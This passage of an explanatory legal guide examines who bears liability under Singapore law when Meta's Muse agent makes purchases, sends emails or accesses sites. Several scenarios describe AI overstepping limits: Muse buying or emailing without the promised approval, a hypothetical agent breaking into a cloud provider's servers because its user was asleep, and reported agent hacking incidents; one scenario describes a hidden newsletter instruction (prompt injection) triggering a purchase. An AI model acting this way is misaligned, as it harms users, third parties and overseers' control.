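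One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought the court should ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

### Does the reasoning work for a language model?

The programs in *Quoine* were deterministic, meaning they always gave the same output for the same input. Someone had written the rule that produced the strange price, so it made sense to ask what he was thinking. No one writes a rule that determines which flight Muse chooses. The choice depends on the model's trained parameters, its instructions, its memory and the text it has just processed.

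A second difference, which could matter more, is that Muse's programmers work for Meta, which isn't a party to the ticket contract. B2C2's programmer worked for B2C2, so his knowledge was the company's knowledge. Even if a Meta engineer knew that Muse tended to exploit obvious pricing errors, it would be odd to attribute that knowledge to Mei Ling.

Suppose an airline accidentally lists a S$900 flight at S$9, Muse finds it, and Mei Ling approves the purchase. A court could ask what she knew when she tapped "Allow", just as the court did with the printer buyers, so it wouldn't need to apply *Quoine*. Meta's approval step therefore keeps most purchases within ordinary contract law.

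The hard case is a S$9 ticket that Muse buys without asking. A test based only on what the programmers knew would almost always favour the buyer, because no engineer had thought about that airline or that fare. That would be strange if Muse's own record contained the words "this looks like a pricing error, so book quickly". A court could follow Mance's approach and ask what a reasonable person would have realised, or it could treat the record as evidence against the person who benefited. Mance's approach seems to fit better when nobody programmed the model's specific choices, but he was dissenting, so it doesn't bind later courts.

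*Quoine* is easier to apply to the seller because airlines' booking systems mostly follow fixed rules. If Mei Ling chooses the wrong date, the programmer of such a system doesn't know about her mistake, so she can't rely on the mistake to cancel the contract.

### What payment rules cover

The *E-Payments User Protection Guidelines* from MAS, the financial regulator, set out how banks and larger e-wallet providers should treat unauthorised payments. They aren't law, but MAS takes compliance into account when it supervises a financial institution. MAS revised the guidelines in December 2024, and anyone making a claim should check for later changes.

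Under the guidelines, a customer shouldn't bear a loss of up to S$1,000 from an unauthorised payment if a third party caused it and she met her own duties. Her duties include keeping passwords and one-time codes secret and reporting problems promptly. If her recklessness was the main cause, she can be liable for the actual loss.

Under the guidelines, the bank should also help to recover money sent to the wrong recipient. A flight booked for the wrong date isn't covered, because the money went to the intended company.

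For credit cards, liability for unauthorised charges depends on the banks' industry code and the card's terms. The code limits a customer's liability to S$100 for charges made before she reports a lost or stolen card, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. This limit is poorly suited to unauthorised purchases made by Muse, because the card has not been lost or stolen.

MAS and IMDA also run the Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024. It covers only fraud in which a scammer impersonates a genuine organisation and tricks someone into entering her login details on a fake website or app. The bank bears the loss if it failed in its listed duties, such as sending alerts for outgoing payments. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed in its own, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss under this framework.

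The framework doesn't cover payments the victim authorised or scams that use malicious software. A prompt injection that makes Muse buy something is probably outside it too, because nobody has entered login details on a fake site. The case is closer if Muse types Mei Ling's bank password into a fake site. She could argue that she "entered" it through her tool, but the framework was plainly written with people in mind.

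A chargeback is often more useful than either set of guidelines. The cardholder asks her bank to reverse a payment under the card network's rules, for instance because she didn't authorise it, the goods never came or they weren't as described. The networks often allow about 120 days to dispute a payment, though a bank may ask for earlier notice. Chargebacks aren't a statutory right, and Singapore has no equivalent of the British law that makes a credit card company jointly liable with the seller for many purchases.

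MAS doesn't appear to have issued rules for payments that AI agents make. A bank could cite the MAS chief's warning about financial logins against a customer who ignored it, but a warning doesn't change who is liable.

### What "unauthorised" means when the user gave access

The MAS guidelines call a payment unauthorised if "any person" initiated it without the account user's actual or imputed knowledge and express or implied consent. Muse isn't a person, so if it buys something by mistake, someone has to decide who initiated the payment. The obvious candidate is Mei Ling, which would make the payment hers.

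Her bank would argue that she gave implied consent when she saved her card in Muse and allowed it to make purchases. She would reply that she had agreed only to purchases she approved one by one, because Meta said Muse worked that way. Her argument holds against Meta, but her bank made no such promise and may not know what Meta told her.

The keyboard sale in Toronto shows that an agent can use a standing permission to do more than the user intended. Robb says he had let Muse reply to Facebook Marketplace messages but expected it to ask again before arranging a visit, according to *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026). He had authorised the replies but had not approved the visit itself. The same could happen with a purchase if Muse treated "buy my usual groceries" as permission to place a S$300 order for a party.

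Separate approval for each purchase avoids much of this argument because it leaves a record of what the user accepted. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* says that Link currently requires a person to review each request. Stripe plans to let people set spending limits and choose when agents can pay without further approval. A user who set a S$1,000 limit would find it much harder to call a S$900 ticket unauthorised.

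The type of information she gave Muse also matters. The guidelines don't treat a number printed on a card as a secret access code, so she doesn't fail to protect an access code just by saving a card in Muse. She probably does fail to protect one if she gives Muse a banking password or a one-time code.

### Consumer protection law and Meta's terms

When IMDA launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026, a reporter asked digital development minister Josephine Teo who would be liable if an agent made an error. She said it was "too early" to settle how to assign liability for the agent itself, but that consumer protection laws still apply however a company provides the service (Young, 2026, *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*). Her remark fairly describes the statutes, which contain no exemption for AI, but it doesn't create a new right.

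The main consumer law is the Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act 2003, which lets a consumer sue a supplier over an unfair practice. Unfair practices include making a false claim or doing anything that might reasonably mislead a consumer. The Act applies if either the supplier or the consumer is resident in Singapore, and suppliers can't exclude it by contract. Its definition of a consumer transaction isn't limited to purchases, so people on Muse's free plan may also be covered.

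The Act covers statements like Meta's claim that Muse "always" asks before a purchase. If Muse bought a ticket without asking, the user could argue that the claim was false and had persuaded her to save her card. Meta might reply that the claim accurately described the design and that a rare fault doesn't make it misleading, but the word "always" weakens that reply.

Sellers can break the Act too, for example by hiding a fee until the last page. If only Muse saw that page, it's unclear whether the Act applies, because the Act protects consumers from being misled and Muse isn't a consumer. A page open to the public would probably still break the Act because it might mislead any customer who read it. If a seller hid a false claim in text that only software could read, the user would have to show that the claim reached her, perhaps through Muse's recommendation.

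For goods, such as a suitcase, the Act also gives buyers a right to repair, replacement, a price reduction or a refund if the item doesn't match the contract. The law generally presumes that a fault appearing within six months was there at delivery. These rules don't apply to flights. Singapore also has no general right to cancel an online purchase after a change of mind, so a buyer who regrets a booking depends on the seller's policy.

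Meta will try to limit what it owes through its contract. ConductAtlas summarises Meta's general terms as supplying products "as is" and excluding liability for indirect losses, lost profits and lost data as far as the law permits. Meta's *Terms of Service* cover its products except where it says that separate terms apply, and it isn't established whether Muse has its own terms in Singapore. Meta has stricter terms for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that it acquired. They make users solely responsible for what their agents do, according to AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. A user should check whether Muse's terms contain anything similar.

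The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 restricts such clauses. Meta can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. For other losses, Meta can exclude liability for negligence or for breach of a consumer contract only if the clause is reasonable, and Meta has to prove that it is. Choosing foreign law doesn't avoid the Act if the user is a consumer who lives in Singapore and took the essential steps to make the contract there.

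A clause excluding indirect losses might well be reasonable, and it might not stop the user from recovering the price of the ticket, since that is a direct loss. A clause making her pay for purchases that Muse made without her approval would be much harder to defend, because Meta controls the approval system and told her to rely on it. Earlier versions of Facebook's terms also capped Meta's total liability at the greater of US$100 or what the user had paid in the past year. A similar cap in Muse's terms would leave a free user well short of S$900 unless a court found the cap unreasonable.

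### The user approves the wrong date

Mei Ling needs to fly to Tokyo on 10 December. In each of these three versions, an airline sells a non-refundable S$900 ticket on its own website, and Muse pays with her Singapore credit card.

In the first, Muse prepares a booking for 20 December. Mei Ling glances at the price, taps "Allow" and notices the date an hour later.

The contract binds the user because the airline received a normal order and didn't know about her mistake. Section 16 of the Electronic Transactions Act won't help her if the website showed a summary before payment, even if only Muse saw it.

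She should still contact the airline immediately, because its fare rules may allow a change for a fee. A chargeback will probably fail because she approved the payment and the airline is ready to provide the flight she bought.

Her claim against Meta depends on where the wrong date came from and what the approval screen showed. If she typed "20 December" herself, she has no real claim. If Muse misread her cousin's email, she could argue that Meta failed to provide its service with reasonable care. Meta would point to her approval, and a court could reduce her damages if the date was clearly visible on the approval screen.

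If the screen showed only "S$900, Tokyo", she would have a much better case. GeekRadar similarly points out that the total for a pair of shoes can look plausible even when the size is wrong.

### Muse buys without approval

This time Mei Ling asks Muse to find flights for 10 December. It finds one and buys it, and no approval request ever appears.

Whether the user is bound probably depends on the permissions she had set. If she had let Muse make purchases, the airline has the stronger argument. She chose the tool, gave it her card and allowed it to place orders that looked like hers, and the airline couldn't see what she and Meta had agreed between themselves. If she had given Muse read-only access and it bought the ticket anyway, the purchase looks more like a stranger using her details. The law doesn't normally bind people to orders that strangers place in their names, although the airline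 might argue that she was careless.

The result could also differ with a Connector. An airline that knows it is dealing with Muse may know that Muse needs the user's approval, and could ask for proof of that approval. The airline's assumption that every order came from the customer would then be less reasonable.

She should tell the airline at once that she didn't approve the ticket, and she shouldn't use it. Flying on it would amount to accepting the purchase.

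At the same time, she can ask her bank for a chargeback, arguing that she didn't authorise the payment. The bank will want to know how Muse got past any security check. If the bank sent a request to her phone and she confirmed it, her claim will probably fail. If Muse read a one-time code in her inbox, the bank may say that she exposed it.

In this version, her best claim is against Meta because it broke a specific promise. She could claim S$900 for breach of contract or rely on the Fair Trading Act. Meta might argue that she had no contract because, as a free user, she gave nothing in return for the promise. She could answer that she accepted Meta's terms and provided data, but that point would be harder to win than the rest of her case. If she wanted that flight anyway and could have used it, Meta would also argue that she had lost little.

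### A hidden instruction causes the purchase

In the third version, Muse reads a hotel newsletter in Mei Ling's inbox. The newsletter contains a hidden instruction to buy a S$900 ticket for a Mr Tan, whom Mei Ling has never met. Muse pays with her card, and she sees no approval request.

She probably isn't a party to this contract, because she isn't the passenger, she didn't place the order and a criminal arranged it. If the ticket is unused, the airline may be willing to cancel it as a fraudulent booking. The law on payments is also more favourable to her here, because a person, the attacker, initiated the payment through Muse without her knowledge. Her bank could still argue that she gave Muse access, but giving access doesn't mean she consented to a stranger's instructions.

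She should report it to her bank and the police quickly, because an airline can't resell a seat after the flight has left. If the airline's site was a fake run by the attacker, she owes the attacker nothing, but recovering the money depends on the bank acting in time.

Her position is worse if Muse did ask and she tapped "Allow" because she expected to pay about S$900 for her own ticket. The bank may treat that as a payment she authorised after someone deceived her, which both the card rules and the Shared Responsibility Framework treat less generously. What the screen showed would again matter, because if it showed Mr Tan's name, she had a chance to stop the purchase.

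She could also claim against Meta for failing to take reasonable care. No safeguard stops every prompt injection, but a fixed approval step is supposed to work even when one succeeds.

### Where to complain

The user should normally report the problem to Meta as well as to the seller and the bank, even if the bank seems likely to refund the money, because Meta holds records that could show what Muse did. Before changing any settings, she should save the approval screen, the activity record, the seller's confirmation and a copy of the terms she accepted.

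The limits below are worth checking before filing, since the authorities revise them from time to time.

| Where to go | What for | Claim limit | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller | Cancellations, changes and faulty goods | None | Refund or change the order |
| The bank or card issuer | Unauthorised payments and chargebacks | None fixed; time limits apply | Reverse the payment |
| Financial Industry Disputes Resolution Centre (FIDReC) | Disputes with a bank, after its final reply | S$150,000 per claim | Make a decision that binds the bank if the customer accepts it |
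| Consumers Association of Singapore (CASE) | Disputes with the seller or Meta | None fixed | Negotiate and mediate, but not order a refund |
| Small Claims Tribunals | Contracts for goods or services | S$20,000, or S$30,000 if both sides agree | Order payment |
| The courts, under the Fair Trading Act | Unfair practices | S$30,000 | Award damages or order a refund |
| Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore (CCCS) | Reports of unfair practices | Not applicable | Act against the business, but not recover one person's money |

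For a S$900 ticket, the Small Claims Tribunals are the realistic last resort. Filing costs an individual about S$10, and the parties appear without lawyers. The claim must be filed within two years, which is also the limit under the Fair Trading Act.

If the company behind Muse is overseas, serving papers on it and enforcing an order may cost more than the ticket, a problem the user wouldn't face in a claim against Singapore Airlines. When the payment was unauthorised, the bank is therefore usually the quickest route, and the user should start there without waiting for Meta to reply.

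## Harm to other people: who could be liable

If Muse harms someone who doesn't use it, that person will usually have to sue Meta or the user in tort, the area of private law covering wrongs other than broken contracts. In most cases they must prove that someone was careless, which is hard when nobody can fully predict what the software will do. A false and damaging email is a partial exception, because an honest mistake is not in itself a defence to defamation.

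IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (the "Legal responsibility paper") is the fullest official discussion of the problem in Singapore. IMDA issued it on 20 May 2026, five months before Muse reached Singapore.

### Who wrote the paper and what it leaves out

The paper summarises discussions that a working group of lawyers, academics, officials and company staff held between March and May 2026. An IMDA official chaired the group with Alexander Woon of the Singapore University of Social Sciences and Cheryl Seah of the law firm Drew & Napier. IMDA lists 27 members, including two from Meta, one from OpenAI and one from Google. The paper's views aren't the positions of Meta or the other members' employers, but Meta would find it hard to argue later that none of its staff had considered how a personal agent might harm outsiders.

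The paper covers only civil liability, mainly under Singapore law. It leaves out criminal law, data protection and insurance, and recommends no specific policy. It therefore doesn't address whether someone could sue under the PDPA, which gives individuals a separate right to claim.

Most members thought contract law and negligence could deal with many cases, perhaps with some adaptation. They also expected claimants, especially consumers, to face serious practical difficulties.

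### Where Meta, the user and a shop fit

The main text divides the people and companies around an agent into seven categories. The last column applies them to Muse.

| Category | Role | For Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provides the language model | Meta, with Muse Spark |
| Tooling provider | Provides tools the agent can use | Meta for the browser; probably ShopBack for its side of the Connector |
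| Platform provider | Provides a platform for building agents | Apparently Meta |
| System provider | Builds the agent | Meta |
| Deployer | Uses an agent for its own business purposes | An employer that gives Muse to staff; nobody when Mei Ling plans a holiday |
| End user | Gives the agent its tasks | Mei Ling |
| Third party | Suffers the effects | Arjun, someone Muse writes to, or a shop whose systems it disrupts |

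The paper defines "deployer" more narrowly than the PDPC's Generative AI Guidelines, under which Meta is probably a deployer. An annex to the paper adds two more categories for companies that coordinate an agent's multi-step work, which Meta also seems to do for Muse.

The group worried that long chains would leave victims unsure whom to sue. Muse's chain is unusually short because Meta companies fill most of the roles. If Muse sends a false message, the victim may not need to show whether the model or the software around it failed, as long as the same Meta company is responsible for both. Connectors complicate this. ShopBack might share the blame if it sent Muse wrong information and Muse acted on it, but it would be a victim if Muse flooded its systems with requests.

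### Proving negligence

**Duty of care.** A claimant must first show that the defendant had a legal duty to take care not to harm them. Under *Spandeck*, a 2007 Court of Appeal decision, the harm must have been foreseeable, the two sides must have had a close enough relationship (proximity), and policy reasons must not count against a duty.

The group generally agreed that carelessness by anyone in the chain could foreseeably harm outsiders. Proximity is harder to show, because Meta does not know of most of the people Muse might affect, and a duty to all of them would come close to a duty to the whole world. Some members replied that the companies with most control over an agent should have its potential victims in mind. That argument applies well to Muse because Meta, unlike a kettle manufacturer that has sold a kettle, still runs every copy in its own cloud after the user signs up.

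**Breach.** Next, the claimant must show that the defendant took less care than it should have. To decide how much care to expect from each party, the group started with what that party controls. A model developer can train the model to follow instructions and can disclose where the model fails to do so. A system provider can test the finished agent and build in approval steps. For the user, members proposed the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", who might read what she approves but couldn't inspect the software.

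An agent's unpredictability makes breach hard to prove because a bad result doesn't show that anyone was careless. Careful testing can miss behaviour that appears only in one person's inbox. The group couldn't say what level of safeguards is reasonable for an agent that makes most of the detailed decisions itself. It also didn't agree that users must watch a general-purpose agent constantly, which would be a heavy burden.

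**Causation.** The carelessness must also have caused the loss. An agent's training, the system around the model and the user's request can all contribute to a single action. Agents can write out their reasoning, but IMDA warns that this account may not accurately represent how the model reached its decision. An entry in Muse's record such as "the user would want this sent" would be useful evidence of why Muse sent the message, but not proof.

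Some members thought courts could handle these cases, since they already divide blame between several careless parties. Others thought a claimant would find it nearly impossible to identify the fault. For example, no fixed number of training examples makes a model "properly trained", so an expert can't simply check whether the developer used enough.

**Foreseeability of the loss.** Finally, the type of harm must have been foreseeable, though the exact way it happened need not be. The group's example was a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. Its owner might not foresee theft but would foresee that the agent could lose money. On this view, someone can be liable even if nobody foresaw what the agent did. But it isn't always easy to distinguish a type of harm from a way of causing it, and a more capable agent could cause a type of harm that nobody had expected.

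Some members went further and argued that everyone already knows agents behave unexpectedly, so anyone who builds or uses one accepts that risk. Taken literally, this argument would make almost any loss foreseeable, but the group recognised that courts would still need a defined type of harm.

### Why product liability and contracts offer little help

Product liability makes a supplier pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody proves the supplier was careless. Singapore has such rules only in narrow areas, such as consumer goods that fail specified safety standards, and they don't cover losses arising from AI. The group thought wider rules could help consumers but cautioned against adopting them without more study.

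The European Union has gone further by treating software as a product in its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A similar law in Singapore still wouldn't help everyone Muse might harm, because the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a ruined reputation or a lost customer on its own.

Contract law helps Arjun even less, because generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, a rule called privity. Meta promised users that Muse would ask before sending an email, but Arjun can't sue on that promise because Meta didn't make it to him. A Singapore statute lets outsiders enforce contract terms meant to benefit them, but companies routinely exclude it in their contracts.

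Arjun never accepted Meta's terms, so under the doctrine of privity, a clause limiting Meta's liability to users doesn't bind him. Meta could still cite its warnings when a court decides whether Meta owed him a duty and how far that duty went.

### The assistant and the midnight class

To test these rules, the group invented a case involving an agent very similar to Muse. Company Y provides a personal assistant agent that can operate a computer. Its terms make users responsible for what the agent does and warn that it may act unexpectedly. Alice, a user, gives the agent access to an online document that contains her contact and card details and is stored by cloud provider Z. She tells the agent with every new task to check with her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact.

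Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document containing her details. It breaks into Z's servers to get them. The intrusion causes Z more downtime and financial loss, and it exposes other customers' documents. Some of those customers lose money to identity thieves.

According to the agent's recorded reasoning, this was a high-impact action that the agent would normally have asked Alice about, but she was probably asleep and the class might fill up. Z had taken standard security precautions.

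The group compared fault-based liability, which is how negligence works now, with strict liability, which a new law would have to introduce for agents. It didn't decide who should pay.

| | Fault-based liability | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| What Z and its customers must prove | A particular party's carelessness caused a foreseeable type of loss | The agent caused the loss; some versions also require a defect |
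| Who pays | Each careless party, or nobody if all took reasonable care | A defined group, such as the model developer and Company Y, whose members then divide the cost |
| Main argument for it | Companies that invest in safety have a defence, and users have a reason to be careful | Victims don't have to trace a technical fault through several companies |
| Main argument against it | Proof may be too expensive or impossible | Companies could face open-ended claims and withdraw useful products |

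Alice would have a good defence to a negligence claim, because she had told the agent to ask first. Y would point to its testing and warnings. Z's customers, who had no part in this, could therefore lose money and have no one they could successfully sue.

Strict liability would fix that, but it would also treat a careful developer like a careless one. Some members saw this as unfair. Others replied that even a careful developer knows agents are unpredictable and chooses to release one anyway. The group also discussed compromises, such as strict liability only for high-risk uses or consumer products, a cap on liability, or a rule that presumes fault unless the company disproves it. The last option seems well suited to Muse because Meta has the logs and the injured person doesn't.

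Meta would have trouble calling a server break-in by Muse unforeseeable, because it knew of similar intrusions, including by its own AI systems, before it launched Muse in Singapore. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Koh reports that Meta, Google and Anthropic soon said their own AI systems had also hacked other organisations. These disclosures weaken an argument that members had considered open to Meta, that breaking into a server was too abnormal for a personal assistant to be foreseeable.

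### A false email about a travel agent

A less dramatic case is more likely. Mei Ling has booked a group tour in Japan through Daniel, her travel agent. She asks Muse to tell the 12 people going that Daniel hasn't confirmed their deposits. Muse has read a news alert about a different Daniel, who is accused of fraud, and confuses the two. It emails 40 of her contacts to say that her travel agent "has been charged with fraud and our deposits are gone". Customers cancel, and Daniel loses S$8,000.

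Daniel's most direct claim is for defamation, which the working group didn't examine. He has to show that the words damaged his reputation, referred to him and reached someone else. The defendant then has to prove that the words were true or establish another defence.

**If Mei Ling approved the email,** she published it, even though Muse wrote it. She may have a defence called qualified privilege for sending it to the 12 travellers. This defence protects an honest statement between people with a shared interest in the subject, and carelessness alone doesn't defeat it. She would struggle to rely on it for the other 28 recipients, who had paid no deposits. The authorities' warning that users may be liable for what their agents do fits this scenario well.

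Daniel could also sue her for negligence, though proximity would again be in dispute. In a 2016 case involving the insurer AXA, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must take care when it writes a reference for a former employee. A customer writing about her travel agent has a looser relationship with him, and courts may be reluctant to let claimants use negligence to avoid the defences in defamation law.

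Meta would argue that Mei Ling's approval, not its software, caused the loss. As with a mistaken purchase, the strength of that argument depends on what the approval screen showed, in this case whether it included the accusation and all 40 names. A person who has to pay damages can seek a contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage, so Mei Ling might recover part of the money from Meta.

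**If she didn't approve it,** her position is stronger because she neither wrote the words nor knew about them. It is stronger still if she had given Muse read-only access. If she had let Muse send emails, Daniel could argue that she had given it general authority to do so. She would answer that Meta had promised to ask her before sending each one. No Singapore court appears to have decided whether a user publishes a message that her agent sends without her knowledge.

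Daniel's case against Meta also improves, because a failed approval step is better evidence of carelessness than a badly worded draft. He can't enforce Meta's promise to Mei Ling, but he can use it to show that Meta knew unapproved emails were a risk. Financial loss from a false accusation is easy to foresee. He would still have to show that Meta owed him a duty.

Daniel could also try to sue Meta for defamation. *Managing liability in agentic AI deployment*, by the Malaysian law firm HHQ, mentions a case in which Google was liable for inaccurate AI search summaries despite its disclaimer. The comparison only partly helps Daniel, because Google shows its summaries to the public under its own name, while Muse's email came from one customer's account.

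If the new law imposed the kind of strict liability the group discussed and covered this type of loss, Daniel could recover from Meta in both versions. Mei Ling's approval would matter only if Meta could then seek a contribution from her.

In either version, she should keep Muse's activity record and send a correction to all 40 people as soon as she learns of the email. A prompt correction could keep Daniel from losing some bookings and reduce what anyone owes him.

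### Shops that block agents

Amazon and the other companies that block outside agents from their computers have security concerns and a commercial interest in dealing with customers directly.

Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on users' behalf within two weeks of the agent's US launch (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*). Amazon had first asked Meta to keep Muse off its site, and Meta refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

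In Singapore, a shop with a Muse Connector has agreed to some access by the agent. The legal risk arises mainly when a customer uses Muse at a shop that has no Connector and whose terms ban automated tools. This may break her contract with the shop, which could then close her account. It is less clear whether using Muse this way could also be a crime.

### When an agent's visit could be unauthorised access

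Section 3(1) of the *Computer Misuse Act 1993* makes it an offence to knowingly cause a computer to perform any function in order to gain unauthorised access to a program or data. A first offender faces a fine of up to S$5,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The maximums rise to S$50,000 and seven years if the offence causes damage, which includes losses of at least S$10,000 from impaired systems or data. The Act can apply to foreign sites if the accused was in Singapore at the time.

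Under section 2(5) of the Act, a person's access is "without authority" if she isn't entitled to control access "of the kind in question" and doesn't have consent to it from someone who is. A shop controls access to its own servers, so the case depends on what access the shop has consented to.

The shop could argue that it let Mei Ling browse in person but never agreed to automated visits, which are a different kind of access. She could answer that she was allowed to see the same pages and that her choice of tool is a matter for contract law. Her answer is stronger for a public product page than for an account page. It is weaker still if the shop has told her to stop or blocked Muse and she tells Muse to find a way around this. Making every breach of a website's terms a crime would also criminalise a lot of trivial behaviour, so a court would have good reason to read the section narrowly.

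**Whose knowledge counts.** Muse isn't a legal person, so it can't commit the offence. A prosecutor would have to prove what Mei Ling or Meta knew. Baker McKenzie describes the 2023 conviction of a trader who sent thousands of his employer's files to his personal accounts. The prosecution had to prove that he knew he was exceeding his authority, and his confidentiality agreement and the firm's repeated reminders helped prove it.

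If Mei Ling asks Muse for the cheapest suitcase and it visits a shop that bans agents, she probably doesn't know about the ban. She may not even know which sites Muse visited. Having clicked "I agree" on the shop's terms years earlier would be weak evidence that she knew, while a recent warning on her screen would be much stronger evidence.

Knowledge is easier to prove against Meta, because a shop can write to it directly, as Amazon did. But Meta could argue that the user was the one accessing the site. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, accepted a similar argument when it lifted an order that had stopped the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent from buying on Amazon. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" its servers in breach of hacking laws. They thought the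 user accesses the site through the agent, according to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) points out that this reasoning protects the developer but could leave the user exposed to liability.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September. The ruling concerned a temporary order, so it didn't finally settle the dispute, and it doesn't bind Singapore courts. Singapore's offence, which is worded differently, covers anyone who knowingly "causes a computer to perform any function" to secure access. Muse's browser runs on Meta's computers, so a prosecutor could argue that Meta and the user both caused the access.

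Placing an order also adds data to the shop's computer. Under section 5, a person commits an offence by doing something she knows will cause an unauthorised modification, and adding data counts as a modification. But a shop that accepts the order and takes the money would find it awkward to argue that it hadn't consented to the modification.

In the hypothetical intrusion into Z's servers, the access was plainly unauthorised, but Alice didn't know about it and had told the agent to ask first. Unless someone at Company Y knew what the agent would do, perhaps nobody had the knowledge that section 3 requires. The victims could still bring civil claims.

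A prosecution of an ordinary shopper seems unlikely, and no Singapore court appears to have considered an AI agent under the Act. Some risk would remain even if the police did not act. The trader's employer prosecuted him privately after the police had sent him an advisory letter and taken no further action. A cautious user can use Muse at shops that have a Connector and shop for herself at those that refuse it.

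### Responses to the paper

Most published responses come from law firms and largely accept the working group's analysis. Rajah & Tann's *IMDA Issues Discussion Paper on Allocation of Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* concludes that the legal principles exist and the difficulty lies in applying them to agents. One of the firm's partners sat on the working group, so this isn't an independent endorsement.

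Hogan Lovells, another law firm, advises developers that broad disclaimers pushing every risk onto users "may not hold up if challenged". It expects clear disclosure of known failures to matter more in showing that a company took reasonable care. By that standard, Meta's general warning that Muse may make mistakes does less to show reasonable care than a specific warning would, such as one that Muse can confuse two people with the same name.

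In *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2026), the consultancy Access Partnership says it expects consumer agents to attract regulators' attention first. It also tells companies that supply tools to agents to reconsider whether they could be liable, which is relevant to Muse's Connector partners.

The group left several subjects for later work, including insurance, criminal law and simpler ways for consumers to resolve disputes. IMDA doesn't appear to have published a follow-up by early December 2026, and no bill on liability for AI agents appears to be before Parliament. For now, anyone Muse harms has to rely on existing law, and would probably have to bring the first case of its kind.
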